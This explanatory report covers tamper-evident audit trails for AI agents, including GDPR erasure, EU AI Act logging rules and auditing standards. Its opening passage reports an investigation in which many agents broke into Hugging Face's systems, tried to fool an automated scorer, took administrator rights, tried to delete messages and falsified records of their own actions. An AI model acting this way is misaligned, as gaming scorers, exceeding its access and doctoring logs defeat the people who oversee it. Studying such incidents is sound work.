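The 17,600 figure is a minimum because it excludes anything Hugging Face couldn't recover. The 1.2 million figure drops to 70,000 because agents had split about 6,000 files into hundreds or thousands of entries each. Messages are also different from actions, and many messages concerned other projects.

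There are slightly more transcripts than agents on the board because METR combined two overlapping sets. OpenAI picked the first set, about 285 transcripts, by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of that selection, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that matched a simple search for use of the message board.

The dates differ for a similar reason. The actions Hugging Face recovered run from 9–13 July, while OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. The earlier actions presumably include preparation on the outside sandbox.

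The accounts also differ on motive, which a counterparty such as Hugging Face can record far less well than what happened to it. Hugging Face wrote of a single agent and inferred that it wanted to steal the test solutions. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, found hundreds of agents that seemed mainly interested in learning how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents' written reasoning doesn't prove what caused their behaviour, but Hugging Face had even less evidence.

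### What was missing and what was false

To test whether its transcripts were complete, METR drew 100 messages at random from the message board and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. Most of the transcripts had small gaps, partly because the test environments had reset themselves, so METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This check would miss an agent that joined the attack without using the board.

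Some communication also took place elsewhere, but OpenAI estimates that this board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the internal service. METR considers that plausible but didn't examine it closely. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each run, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times of individual actions. OpenAI retrieved 20 exact times so that they could check their method.

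The message board was a valuable second record, but it didn't meet Zhao's condition that the audited party can't alter the independent writer's record. Agents had administrator rights on the systems that ran the service by 19 July, and OpenAI copied the board for METR on 20 July. METR saw agents try to delete messages but saw no attempt succeed. It thinks significant changes are unlikely but can't rule them out. If OpenAI had copied the board to a separate system every hour, the investigators could have checked for changes.

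In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions. METR found only small, obvious tests of this kind, and warns that more skilful falsification would be harder to see.

This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report, according to which none of the tampering OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. METR found the false entries in transcripts OpenAI had supplied, and believed a scorer would have used transcripts like these. OpenAI may have been referring to different logs, or to attempts to edit entries afterwards, which METR never saw succeed either. The two reports appeared on the same day, and METR hadn't seen OpenAI's before publication, so neither addresses the discrepancy.

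### Reading more than people can read

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so nobody could read them all. Hugging Face used AI agents to build its timeline. According to the software company Elastic, Hugging Face had to run its own models for this because the safety filters on commercial models blocked the attack material. An operator that plans to use a hosted model for an investigation should test beforehand whether the model can process the evidence without being blocked.

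METR ran into the same kind of filters until OpenAI switched them off for its work. It then used about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked samples by hand, but often had to trust the rest. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators didn't notice some of these errors for a while.

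The review also had a possible conflict of interest, because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that METR used to read the evidence. METR noticed that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and once played down a plainly malicious action. METR found no deliberate deception but isn't confident that it would have detected any. A second model from another developer would have been a sensible precaution, as would more mechanical checks like the tracing of the 100 messages, which anyone with the same files can repeat.

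## Erasing personal data without breaking the trail

Comparing records works best when several parties keep full records for a long time, but the customer in case 4471 may want the shop to erase hers. Her message, account number and order are personal data, and EU law sometimes gives her the right to have them erased. Keeping everything forever would probably break the law, but if the shop simply deletes the record, the hash chain no longer verifies and a reviewer can't tell a lawful deletion from a cover-up.

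### What the GDPR requires

Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an organisation hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and only for as long as that purpose requires. Under Article 17, a person can demand erasure if, for example, the organisation no longer needs the data, or if she withdraws her consent and the organisation has no other legal ground for processing the data.

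Article 17 makes exceptions for data an organisation needs to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend legal claims. It also makes exceptions for freedom of expression, public health, and archiving or research. It has no exception for keeping an audit trail complete, although a purpose such as handling complaints can justify keeping data for some time.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, applies these rules to blockchains in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). The guidelines only partly cover a chain that one organisation runs for itself, as the shop does, but the EDPB thinks their safeguards could be useful for any chain. Its main advice is to keep personal data off the chain and store only proof that the data exist on it, such as a digest made with a secret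 key. An organisation that ignores this advice can't excuse itself by saying that its chain makes erasure impossible, because "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance".

Corrections are easier than erasures because the shop can often add an entry that cancels the wrong one. The wrong entry stays in the chain, though, and may itself need erasing.

### Why a plain digest isn't enough

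Suppose the refund agent confirms a customer's identity by her date of birth, and the harness stores only a digest of the date. A century has about 36,500 days, so an employee with a copy of the trail can try every one in less than a second on an ordinary computer. A ten-digit account number has ten billion possible values, but a modern graphics card can test them all within a minute.

Deleting the birth date from the customer database doesn't help, because the employee never needed the database. The EDPB therefore considers digests without a salt or key generally inadequate for personal data on a public blockchain.

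### A salted digest for each field

Reilly, whose draft register of AI systems came up earlier, gives every field of a record its own salted digest:

`c = H(name || 0x00 || salt || 0x00 || value)`

The salt is a random number of at least 128 bits, which the operator keeps secret and never uses twice. Because the formula includes the field's name, the shop can't present the digest of "2 March" as the refund date in one dispute and the delivery date in another. The zero bytes (0x00) separate the parts, but a salt can itself contain a zero byte, and the draft sets only a minimum length for it. Developers should use a fixed salt length, or a dishonest operator might be able to claim two different values for one digest.

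The employee would now have to test each date with every one of the 2^128 possible salts, or about 3.4 × 10^38. At a trillion attempts per second, testing a single date would take about ten billion billion years. With ten fields per refund and a thousand refunds a day, the salts take up only 58 megabytes a year.

Using this method for single decisions goes beyond the draft. Reilly forbids prompts, model outputs and direct identifiers in his register, even as salted digests, reasoning that a digest can confirm a guess. An adapted record for the refund could look like this (the salts and digests are invented).

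| Field | Value | Salt begins | Digest begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| `account` | The customer's account number | d271 | 8c3e |
| `amount` | €120 | 05b9 | 41fa |
| `birth_date` | 14 June 1988 | e83c | b705 |
| `message` | Her request for a refund | 6a10 | 2d96 |

The trail holds the field names, the digests and the root of a small Merkle tree built from the digests. The values and salts are in a separate store with restricted access.

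### Disclosing one field and erasing another

On 20 April, the reviewer asks whether the €120 went to the customer's own account. The shop discloses the `account` field by providing its value, its salt and the neighbouring digests in the tree. The reviewer then does the following:

1. Hash the field name, salt and value, and compare the result with 8c3e.
2. Combine this digest with its neighbours to compute the record's root.
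3. Check that the root matches the one in the trail.
4. Check that an outside checkpoint covers the record.

The reviewer can now compare the account number with the bank's entry. The birth date stays hidden because it has its own salt. Without the last two checks, the reviewer would know only that somebody had signed a value.

The shop also signs each disclosure, together with the recipient's name and, where useful, an expiry date. Reilly says this makes a leak traceable, but the recipient can leave out the signed wrapper and pass on only the value, the salt and the digests, which are enough to convince anyone who can see the trail. People can also still check a digest after the expiry date.

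Suppose the shop no longer needs the birth date after 90 days, on 31 May. It erases the date in this way:

1. It destroys the date and its salt in every copy it controls, including backups.
2. It adds an erasure record with the number of the original record, the field's name, the time and the reason, but nothing that identifies the customer.
3. It leaves b705 where it is, so the record's root and the chain still verify.

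Anyone who received the birth date earlier still has it, and cryptography can't delete their copies. Article 19 of the GDPR requires the shop to tell these recipients about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

The draft is inconsistent about values from a small range. It says in one place that they remain guessable after erasure, and in another that nobody can test guesses without the salt. The second statement is correct if the shop has destroyed every copy of the salt. If a copy survives in a forgotten backup, anyone who finds it can recover the birth date with at most 36,500 guesses. The erasure record can't rule out a surviving copy, because it proves only that the shop claimed to have destroyed the salt.

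### Destroying a key instead

The shop could also encrypt the content and later destroy the key. It would need a separate key for each customer or record, as in the Agent Flight Recorder prototype. Destroying a 32-byte key makes every copy of the encrypted content unreadable, including copies on old backups that are hard to find and edit.

Destroying the key leaves the whole message in the encrypted file. The EDPB points out that this protects the content only until somebody breaks the algorithm, and not at all if the key has already leaked. The chain is kept forever, and no encryption will last that long. A salted digest is safer in this respect because its 32 bytes are too few to contain the text of a letter. Even someone who broke the hash function could do little more than confirm a guess about the text.

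*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that checks agents' tool calls before they run and includes what Kodathala calls crypto-erasure. The gateway encrypts messages, tool arguments and results. When a row of its log passes the retention period, the software clears the encrypted content, marks the row as redacted, and adds an entry about the redaction to the hash chain. It never deletes a row. The chain still verifies because each row's hash covers the decision and a digest of the content, not the encrypted content itself.

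This method deletes the encrypted data and leaves the key intact, despite its name. The gateway has one master key for all content, so destroying that key would erase everyone's data at once. If a backup still contains the deleted content, anyone with the master key can read it.

Some information also survives the redaction:

- Kodathala mentions no salt for the content digests, so somebody could guess a short or predictable message.
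- The chain keeps the reason for each refusal, for example "path_denied:/etc/passwd". If the agent had tried to open a file named after a customer, her name could remain there.
- The gateway issues receipts as QR codes, which contain identifiers and a digest of the message. They are meant to survive forwarding and screenshots, and on average 94% still verified after eight kinds of handling, with 25 trials of each. The shop can't recall these images when it erases the message.

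The evidence for erasure is thin. The software passes all 58 of its own tests, which cover crypto-erasure among other functions, but Kodathala reports no timing for erasure and no attempt to recover erased content. He reports that a decision with two encrypted database writes takes at most 0.03 milliseconds, which would mean encryption adds very little time, but this is surprisingly fast for writes that reach a disk.

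The shop can combine the two methods by storing each customer's values and salts in a file encrypted with a key unique to that customer. Destroying the key makes the values and salts unreadable, while the salted digests stay in the trail. To erase a single field, such as the birth date, the shop would need either a separate key for that field or to rewrite the file.

### What the reviewer can no longer check

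After 31 May, the trail still shows that the agent checked the customer's identity and accepted the answer, but nobody can find out whether she gave the right date. The EDPB describes such an entry as one that has lost its meaning and remains only so that others can verify the rest of the chain.

How much the reviewer loses depends on which field is erased. Anyone can still compare €120 with the €200 limit and 11 March with the deadline after the shop erases the birth date, but erasing the message makes it impossible to re-run the model on the original input. If the shop had stored one digest for the whole record, erasing the birth date would have made the amount uncheckable too, which is a good reason to store a separate digest for each field.

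Giving each record a fresh salt also means that once the salts are erased, nobody can show that the approved account received the money. The account number appears in both the agent's proposal and the payment order, but the different salts produce different digests. The shop can match them only while it still has the salts. To preserve the comparison, the payment order could refer to the proposal's digest instead of including a new one. An outside auditor could also check a random sample before the erasure date and sign the results, although later reviewers would have to trust that auditor.

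A dishonest shop could use erasure to destroy evidence. A reviewer can check for this by comparing the erasure records with the retention rules in force at the time. Erasing every birth date after 90 days is routine, but it would be hard to explain erasing only the messages of customers who complained, a week after each complaint. If content is missing and no erasure record covers it, the reviewer should treat it as lost or hidden.

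### Retention periods and legal holds

The EDPB wants organisations to set a retention period for each piece of data according to its purpose, and rejects keeping data for the lifetime of the chain by default. The hypothetical shop might use this schedule.

| Content | Purpose | Kept for |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | Confirming identity | 90 days |
| Customer's message, model's stated reason | Handling complaints | Until the time limit for claims has passed |
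| Amount, account, bank reference | Bookkeeping | The period set by tax law |
| Field digests, verdicts, policy versions, erasure records | Verifying the trail | The life of the trail, with a written justification |

The shop could start a new trail each year and delete the old one when the last retention period for its records ends, keeping only the final checkpoint. It couldn't do this with records on a public blockchain, because many other parties hold copies.

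A legal hold is an instruction to stop deleting records that may matter in a dispute. If the customer claims compensation on 20 April for the late payment, the shop should suspend deletion for case 4471. Article 17 permits this only for data the claim requires. That covers the message and payment details but probably not the birth date, which the shop can still erase on 31 May. Under Article 18, the customer can also ask the shop to keep data it no longer needs if she needs it for a legal claim.

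The deletion software has to check for holds before it destroys a salt or key, because destroying one is irreversible. The shop should also record when each hold began, which cases it covers and when it ended, so that "legal hold" doesn't become an excuse for keeping everything.

### Metadata and trade secrets

The refund's records also contain a customer number, order number 88213 and a bank reference. Erasing the message and birth date doesn't make the records anonymous if the customer number can still be matched to her name in another database. The EDPB stresses that retention periods apply to such identifiers too.

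Even a trail made up only of salted digests leaks information through its timing and size. Reilly notes that a burst of suspension entries can reveal an incident before the operator announces it. He suggests adding entries in batches at fixed times and filling unused fields so that blanks reveal nothing. The harness still has to write a payment order to the trail before sending the order, so the shop can delay only the entry's publication.

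Checkpoints have a similar weakness because they include the number of records. If each refund produces seven records, a competitor who sees the count rise by 7,000 in a day can work out that the shop granted about 1,000 refunds. The shop could instead publish a salted digest of each checkpoint and disclose the checkpoint itself only to the witness and reviewers.

The trail may also hold trade secrets, such as the agent's instructions and the rules for detecting fraud. A fraudster who knows that refunds up to €200 need no human approval could claim €190 to avoid review. The shop can show a customer just the clause that applied to her, but an auditor needs the whole policy and usually signs a confidentiality agreement. When a customer asks for her own data, recital 63 of the GDPR allows the shop to protect its trade secrets, but not by refusing her all information.

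Reviewers also have little reason to limit their requests, because asking for another field takes almost no effort. Reilly suggests that operators log the requests too, which would make excessive ones visible.

### Whether the remaining digest is personal data

The digest is personal data for the shop as long as the shop has the salt. Reilly writes that he knows of no jurisdiction that has settled whether the digest is still personal data after the shop has destroyed the value and the salt.

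The EDPB states that a salted digest is personal data. Once the salt is deleted, it says, the digest "should not be linkable" to the original, provided that the salt was well chosen and never leaked and the algorithm remains unbroken. It doesn't explicitly say that the digest is then anonymous, and it also advises against putting hashed personal data on a blockchain at all. The EDPB (2025) was more definite in a plain-language summary of the earlier draft, which said that the proof alone can't identify anyone once the data outside the chain are gone. During the consultation, Athenas Zephyr Consulting asked for a clear answer about digests whose secret salt has been destroyed. The law firm Slaughter and May notes in *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* that the final text changed very little.

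The guidelines express more confidence in "perfectly hiding" schemes, in which every possible value fits the published proof equally well, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't reveal the right one. The formula above isn't perfectly hiding. With a 128-bit salt, 36,500 dates produce about 2^143 combinations of date and salt, but there are 2^256 possible digests, so almost certainly only one date fits b705. Finding that date is infeasible in practice, but unlimited computing power could reveal it.

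That may be enough. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) require the likelihood of identification to be insignificant, not zero. They also warn that anonymous data can become personal again as technology improves, and recommend checking for this periodically. The EDPB guidelines are a draft, open for comment until 30 October 2026 according to SKW Schwarz's *Guidelines on the Anonymisation of Personal Data* (2026). The draft expressly gives no guidance on laws that require erasing the original data.

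Whether coded data counts as personal can also depend on who holds it. In *EDPS v SRB*, an EU agency had passed coded survey responses to the consultancy Deloitte and kept the key. The EU's Court of Justice held that such coding can, depending on the circumstances, prevent others from identifying people, as William Fry's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard* explains. Chiara (2025) calls this the "relative approach" to personal data. The EDPB opposed a proposal to write parts of the ruling into the GDPR's definition of personal data, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation*.

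Under this approach, a witness that holds only a checkpoint covering thousands of records probably has no personal data. But when a hosting company stores the full trail on the shop's behalf, the EDPB judges that data from the shop's perspective. If the shop can identify the customer, the digests are personal data for the hosting company too.

For his register, Reilly recommends the cautious course of leaving fields that may contain personal data out of the trail and referring to an internal system instead. The refund agent's trail would lose too much this way, because nobody could then use it to check whether the shop had changed the customer's message or account number. Salted digests seem worth the legal uncertainty there, provided the shop treats them as personal data until a court or regulator decides otherwise, and deletes them along with the old trail.

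## What laws and standards require

The GDPR limits how long the shop can keep personal data. Other laws set minimum periods, and some specify what an organisation has to record and how it must protect the records. The EU AI Act is the most relevant to agents, but older rules for stockbrokers and newer ones for automated cars are more detailed. (California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act concern published safety frameworks, not records of single decisions.)

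### What Article 12 covers

Article 12 of the AI Act is short. As the European Commission's *Article 12* shows, its first paragraph requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" for as long as they are in use. The second paragraph, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, gives three purposes. The logs must capture events that are relevant for:

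- identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or may have changed substantially;
- helping the provider monitor the system after putting it on the market;
- helping the deployer monitor the system in operation.

The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system. If the shop bought its refund agent, the vendor would be the provider and the shop the deployer. If the shop built the agent itself, the shop would be both.

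All three purposes concern how the system behaves in general. A log showing that an agent's error rate rose from 2% to 9% in March would help with all three, but it wouldn't explain one customer's refund. The Act also largely lets providers choose what to record. *Record-keeping*, aai-institute's guide for engineers, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on this.

The exception is remote biometric identification, for example comparing faces on a surveillance camera with a watchlist. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from a German engineering association, lists the minimum these systems must log: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The list doesn't include the software version. It also doesn't require input data for faces that the system failed to match, so a reviewer couldn't use the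 log to find out whom the system had missed.

### Six months, and who can ask for the logs

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial law already requires.

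The six months are a minimum. If the refund agent were a high-risk system, and six months were appropriate, the shop could delete the log of 2 March at the beginning of September. If a customer complained in October, the log might already be gone. The provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market, but that documentation describes the system and doesn't record what it did on 2 March.

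Both duties apply only to logs under the company's control. If the vendor hosts the agent and the shop sees only a dashboard, the shop may have no log to keep. The shop's contract should give it a copy of the log, or at least a right to obtain one.

Article 21 of the EU AI Act requires providers to give an authority access to the logs on reasoned request. Deployers must also cooperate with the authorities. The Act sets no general deadline for producing the logs, whereas Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours for a proof drill. Article 86 lets a person affected by certain high-risk decisions demand an explanation of the AI system's role, but it doesn't entitle her to the logs.

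According to the developer post *EU AI Act Article 12 takes effect August 2* (2026), penalties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The EU has since changed the August 2 date.

### Which systems, and from when

Article 12 applies only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. The second is AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

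Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the rules for both groups. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The new dates, as set out in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, are:

- 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses;
- 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

The refund agent probably falls into neither group. If the shop also let it decide which customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, that use would probably be high-risk.

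Modulos, which sells compliance software, explains that a high-risk system already in service before these dates is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly. If a public authority uses the system, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. For an agent, it will be difficult to decide which updates count as significant. A new model or payment tool might, but correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions surely wouldn't. A company relying on the exemption will need a good version history to show what it has changed, even though Article 12 doesn't yet apply.

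### Does Article 12 require tamper evidence?

Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not require logs to be append-only. It doesn't mention hashes, signatures, write-once storage or outside witnesses. It also doesn't specify who must write the log, so the harness being audited can be the only writer.

Companies that sell logging tools often present tamper evidence as the way to comply. TensorTrail's *EU AI Act Article 12* first summarises the requirement without mentioning tampering, then presents "immutable audit traces", hash chains, Merkle roots and signatures as its product's way of meeting it. These may be good features, but the page's summary doesn't show that the law requires them. The developer post attributes similar demands to law firms' guidance and notes that the Act sets no technical standard for automatic recording.

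The phrase "lifetime of the system" describes how long a system must be able to record events. A separate rule sets the retention period. Flux Point Studios, another vendor, emphasises the phrase and argues that a company shouldn't rely solely on a supplier's logs, because the system may outlive the contract. This is sensible advice, since a shop that changes suppliers in June may still need the logs from May.

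One could reasonably argue that Article 12 implies some protection against alteration. It requires "a level of traceability" appropriate to the system's purpose, and a log that any employee can rewrite provides little traceability in a dispute. An authority might therefore expect more protection for a system that screens job applicants than for one that sorts spare parts. However, Article 12 ties traceability to the three monitoring purposes, and a company can monitor its system with an ordinary database. The Act's cybersecurity rules in Article 15 don't settle the question, because they concern attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter how a system behaves, whereas the main worry with an audit trail is that the operator might alter it.

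The text seems to me to favour the narrower reading. No court can have decided the question, because the duty doesn't apply yet. The Act doesn't require logs that would let an authority detect alterations, but a company that alters its logs would still take a legal risk, because the Act separately penalises giving authorities incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request.

### Two unfinished standards

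Technical standards could fill some of these gaps. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1 is its European counterpart. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the European standard refers to the international one for its technical foundation and links it to the AI Act. Once the EU has cited a European standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

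In June 2026, Smith reported that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and that the European one was at the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment on it. Neither appears to have come out since. ISO (2026) doesn't include 24970 among the standards it published in July, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* and the German standards institute DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) both label it a final draft. DIN's title for it already cites "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", however, which suggests that publication is close.

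The European standard will take longer. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which contains the draft, forecasts publication on 30 May 2027. If the EU cites the standard promptly, providers of Annex III systems would have about six months to adopt it.

The international draft of November 2025, in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), leaves a lot to the organisation. In such documents, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility, so the choice of verb matters:

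| Subject | What the 2025 draft contains | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of events | Consider risk when deciding which events to detect and log | Requirement |
| Accuracy | Design the logging so that it represents those events accurately | Requirement |
| Protection | Identify the organisation's own integrity and confidentiality requirements | Requirement |
| Links between records | Make them traceable if risk management needs it and it is technically feasible | Conditional requirement |
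| Timestamps | Add one to each entry about an event | Recommendation |
| Tamper checks | Check that log data is accurate, complete and free of tampering | Possibility |
| Who writes the log | A component inside the AI system or an external one | Either |

An operator could therefore follow this draft with a plain log written by the harness, provided it had considered the risks and concluded that this was enough. Under the draft, log entries can also come from outside observers, so an operator could set up a second writer. The draft requires the technical documentation to explain, where applicable, how the system handles failures such as a full log memory, which would help a reviewer who finds an unexplained gap.

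According to VDE's summary of the rest of the international draft, the information to log focuses on errors: codes, severity, failed operations, retries and recovery steps. The draft gives third parties access to the logs only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion, so an auditor who wants to keep the evidence for a lawsuit would have to agree on this in advance.

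The European draft gives more detail on the aims of logging. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This would give operators a reason to record the system's version, but the definition doesn't mention customers or their individual cases.

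Under the draft's definitions, an event can also be an expected change that doesn't happen, so the missing bank payment on the evening of 7 March would count as one. The draft defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", so a hash-chained log with a missing refund would fail the definition. Buyers should ask vendors whether they use "integrity" in this broader sense.

The draft also says that if an identified hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider has to keep the logs until somebody can identify and attribute the harm, which could take much longer than six months. The clause on log protection shares a single page with the clauses on implementation and retention, so it is unlikely to prescribe a detailed cryptographic method. The text may still change after the enquiry.

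### Stockbrokers' records in the United States

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is an example of a legal requirement for tamper evidence. It governs how stockbrokers and securities dealers preserve their records, while Rule 17a-3 lists most of the records they must make. For each customer order, a broker must record the terms, the account, when the order arrived, any change or cancellation, and the price at which it was executed. Firms must also keep the business messages they send and receive, which presumably include messages an AI agent writes to customers. Neither rule specifically covers an agent's tool calls or the proposals it abandoned.

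Brokers must keep order records and messages for three years and their main ledgers for six. The records have to be easily accessible for the first two years. Brokers must also keep each version of their compliance manuals until three years after they stop using it. An inspector can therefore find out which rules applied on a given day, but has to look them up by date because the order record doesn't identify the manual version.

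For a long time, a broker that stored these records electronically had to use write-once storage. Many firms ended up with a separate archive that they used only for the regulator. In October 2022, the SEC added an alternative, so a broker can now choose between:

- write-once storage, as before;
- a system that keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion, including who made it where applicable, and from which the firm can recreate the original.

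Suppose a broker had stored the refund, and an employee changed €120 to €150. Write-once storage would keep the €120 record, and the €150 could only be saved as a new one. With the audit-trail alternative, the current record would show €150, and the trail would show who replaced the €120 and when. The alternative is easier to use with everyday business software, but the broker's own system writes the trail, so an administrator who can edit both the record and the trail could hide a change. The rule requires safeguards for the trail's authenticity, but not an outside witness. The SEC also explained that the trail applies to final records, not drafts, so it doesn't show changes made before the firm completed a record.

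Inspection powers are much stronger than under the AI Act. SEC staff, the brokers' self-regulatory bodies and state regulators can request any stored record, and the firm must be ready to provide it immediately. They can demand both a readable copy and a usable electronic version, along with the audit trail if the firm uses one. A senior executive or an outside company must also promise in writing to hand over the records if the firm fails to. An outside company in this role can access the firm's records but doesn't write its own.

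The rule has not prevented incomplete records. In September 2022, the SEC announced penalties totalling more than $1.1 billion against 16 Wall Street firms whose employees had discussed business in text messages on their personal phones. The firms hadn't preserved most of these messages, and write-once storage protects only the records that reach it.

### The recorder in an automated car

UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that steer, accelerate and brake a car in its lane for long periods without driver input. A car with such a system must have a data recorder, mainly so that investigators can tell whether the driver or the system was in control at a given moment.

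The recorder logs when the system switches on or off, how the driver takes over, requests for the driver to take control, emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and serious failures. Each entry has a date, a time accurate to within a second and, where relevant, a reason. It must also be possible to identify the software version present at the time of each entry. Record 4 similarly links the refund decision to a version.

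The recorder doesn't store camera images. It can show that the system was driving at 10:14:05, but not whether the system had detected a pedestrian. A separate event data recorder may hold the car's speed and braking in the seconds around a crash, which helps reconstruct the car's movement but not the system's decision.

The regulation leaves retention and access largely to national law. Germany's Road Traffic Act requires the data it covers to be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. The authorities that punish traffic offences can request the data. The car's owner must also arrange for others to receive it if they need it for a legal claim after an accident. When the recorder's memory is full, new entries replace the oldest ones. An investigator can read the recorder through the car's standard diagnostic port, even after a crash of a specified severity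 or a loss of the main power supply. The AI Act has no comparable requirement for a common way to read logs.

The regulation requires "adequate" protection against manipulation and gives anti-tampering design as an example, but it doesn't prescribe a method. An approval authority assesses the system before the manufacturer can sell the car, but after an accident the investigators depend on a recorder that the manufacturer supplied. The driver can't control what the recorder writes, so its records are useful against a driver who falsely blames the system. They are weaker evidence in the manufacturer's favour, because the manufacturer may be at fault. The shop has the same problem with a vendor that supplies both the refund agent and its log.

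### How the regimes compare

None of these regimes would be enough for the refund of 2 March. The shop could take the record of changes from the brokers' rule and the version link from the car regulation, but none of the regimes requires a second writer, so the shop would have to arrange for one itself. The Internet-Drafts for agent records are closer to its needs, but they have no legal force.

| | EU AI Act | ISO/IEC 24970, 2025 draft | SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 | UN Regulation No. 157 |
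|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Specified only for matches in remote biometric identification | Those relevant to detecting events | Order terms and business messages | Driver interventions, but no camera images |
| Policy version | No explicit field in the log | No field among the example parts of a log entry | All versions of compliance manuals, without a link to each order | Software version for each entry |
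| Outcome | No general requirement | System outputs, but not necessarily their effects | Execution price and, where feasible, time | Detected collisions and emergency manoeuvres |
| Tamper evidence | No explicit requirement | Optional checks; the organisation identifies its own integrity needs | Write-once storage or a trail of all changes | "Adequate" protection, with no set method |
| Independent writer | No requirement | Possible, but no requirement | No requirement | No requirement; the manufacturer supplies the recorder |
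| Retention | At least six months, subject to other laws | According to the organisation's retention policy | Three or six years for most records | Oldest entries go first when the memory is full; national law can set periods |

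## How an auditor tests a claim against the trail

The laws and drafts above cover what an operator has to record. Accountants already have rules for reaching a verdict from such records. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the IAASB, the board that sets international auditing standards, covers engagements in which an auditor checks a statement about something other than past financial results. The shop's statement that it pays refunds on time would qualify.

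Before accepting the work, the auditor must establish, among other things, that suitable criteria exist and that she can expect to get the evidence she needs. Criteria are the benchmarks for judging the statement. They must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to the readers of her report. According to ICAEW, a British accountancy body, the parties can use established criteria or develop new ones for the engagement. "The bank books the payment within five calendar days" would be suitable, but "we treat customers fairly" would first need a definition of fairness.

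If the shop refuses to let her see the bank's statements and she expects this to leave her unable to reach a conclusion, she can't accept the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires her to. The shop also can't change the terms halfway without a reasonable justification. If she finds a late refund of €120 and the shop then asks her to look only at refunds below €100, she still can't ignore the late one.

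Readers of the auditor's report should check which level of assurance it gives. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to state an opinion, such as "the shop paid its refunds on time". For limited assurance, she does less work and reports only whether anything led her to believe the statement was materially wrong.

### Testing in two directions

The auditor tests occurrence, meaning whether the recorded events happened, by picking refunds from the shop's trail and looking for each payment in the bank's books. She tests completeness, meaning whether the trail contains every event, by picking payments from the bank's books and looking for each one in the trail. She has to start the completeness test from the bank's books because she can't pick a refund from the trail if the harness never recorded it.

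If the trail records €120 and the bank records €150, ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to work out which further checks would resolve the discrepancy. She could ask the customer what arrived, or look for the order in the payment gateway's log.

### Four things to fix in advance

Zhao and colleagues adapt the preconditions of ISAE 3000 to AI agents. They define a claim as auditable if it specifies a policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records required and who writes them, and a decision rule. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. The table applies this definition to their example, a firm whose agent emails documents, and to the constructed shop.

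| Element | "A person approves every external email" | "We pay refunds on time" |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: a signed-in person must first approve a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's digest | Version 7, digest 3fa9: payment within five calendar days |
| Actions and period | Emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm, 1–31 March 2026 | Refunds the agent granted, 1–8 March 2026 |
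| Records and writers | Agent's log (the agent); grants (the authorisation server); deliveries (the mail gateway) | Promises (the shop); replies to customers (the email server); payments (the bank) |
| Decision rule | Compare every delivery with the grants | Compare every reply that grants a refund with the bank's payments |

The auditor and the operator have to agree on all four before she reads any records. Otherwise the shop could look through March's records and choose a week without late payments, much as research teams switch their measures after seeing the results. Zhao and colleagues advise operators to write each public claim in this form before publishing it, and to keep the completed worksheet with the claim.

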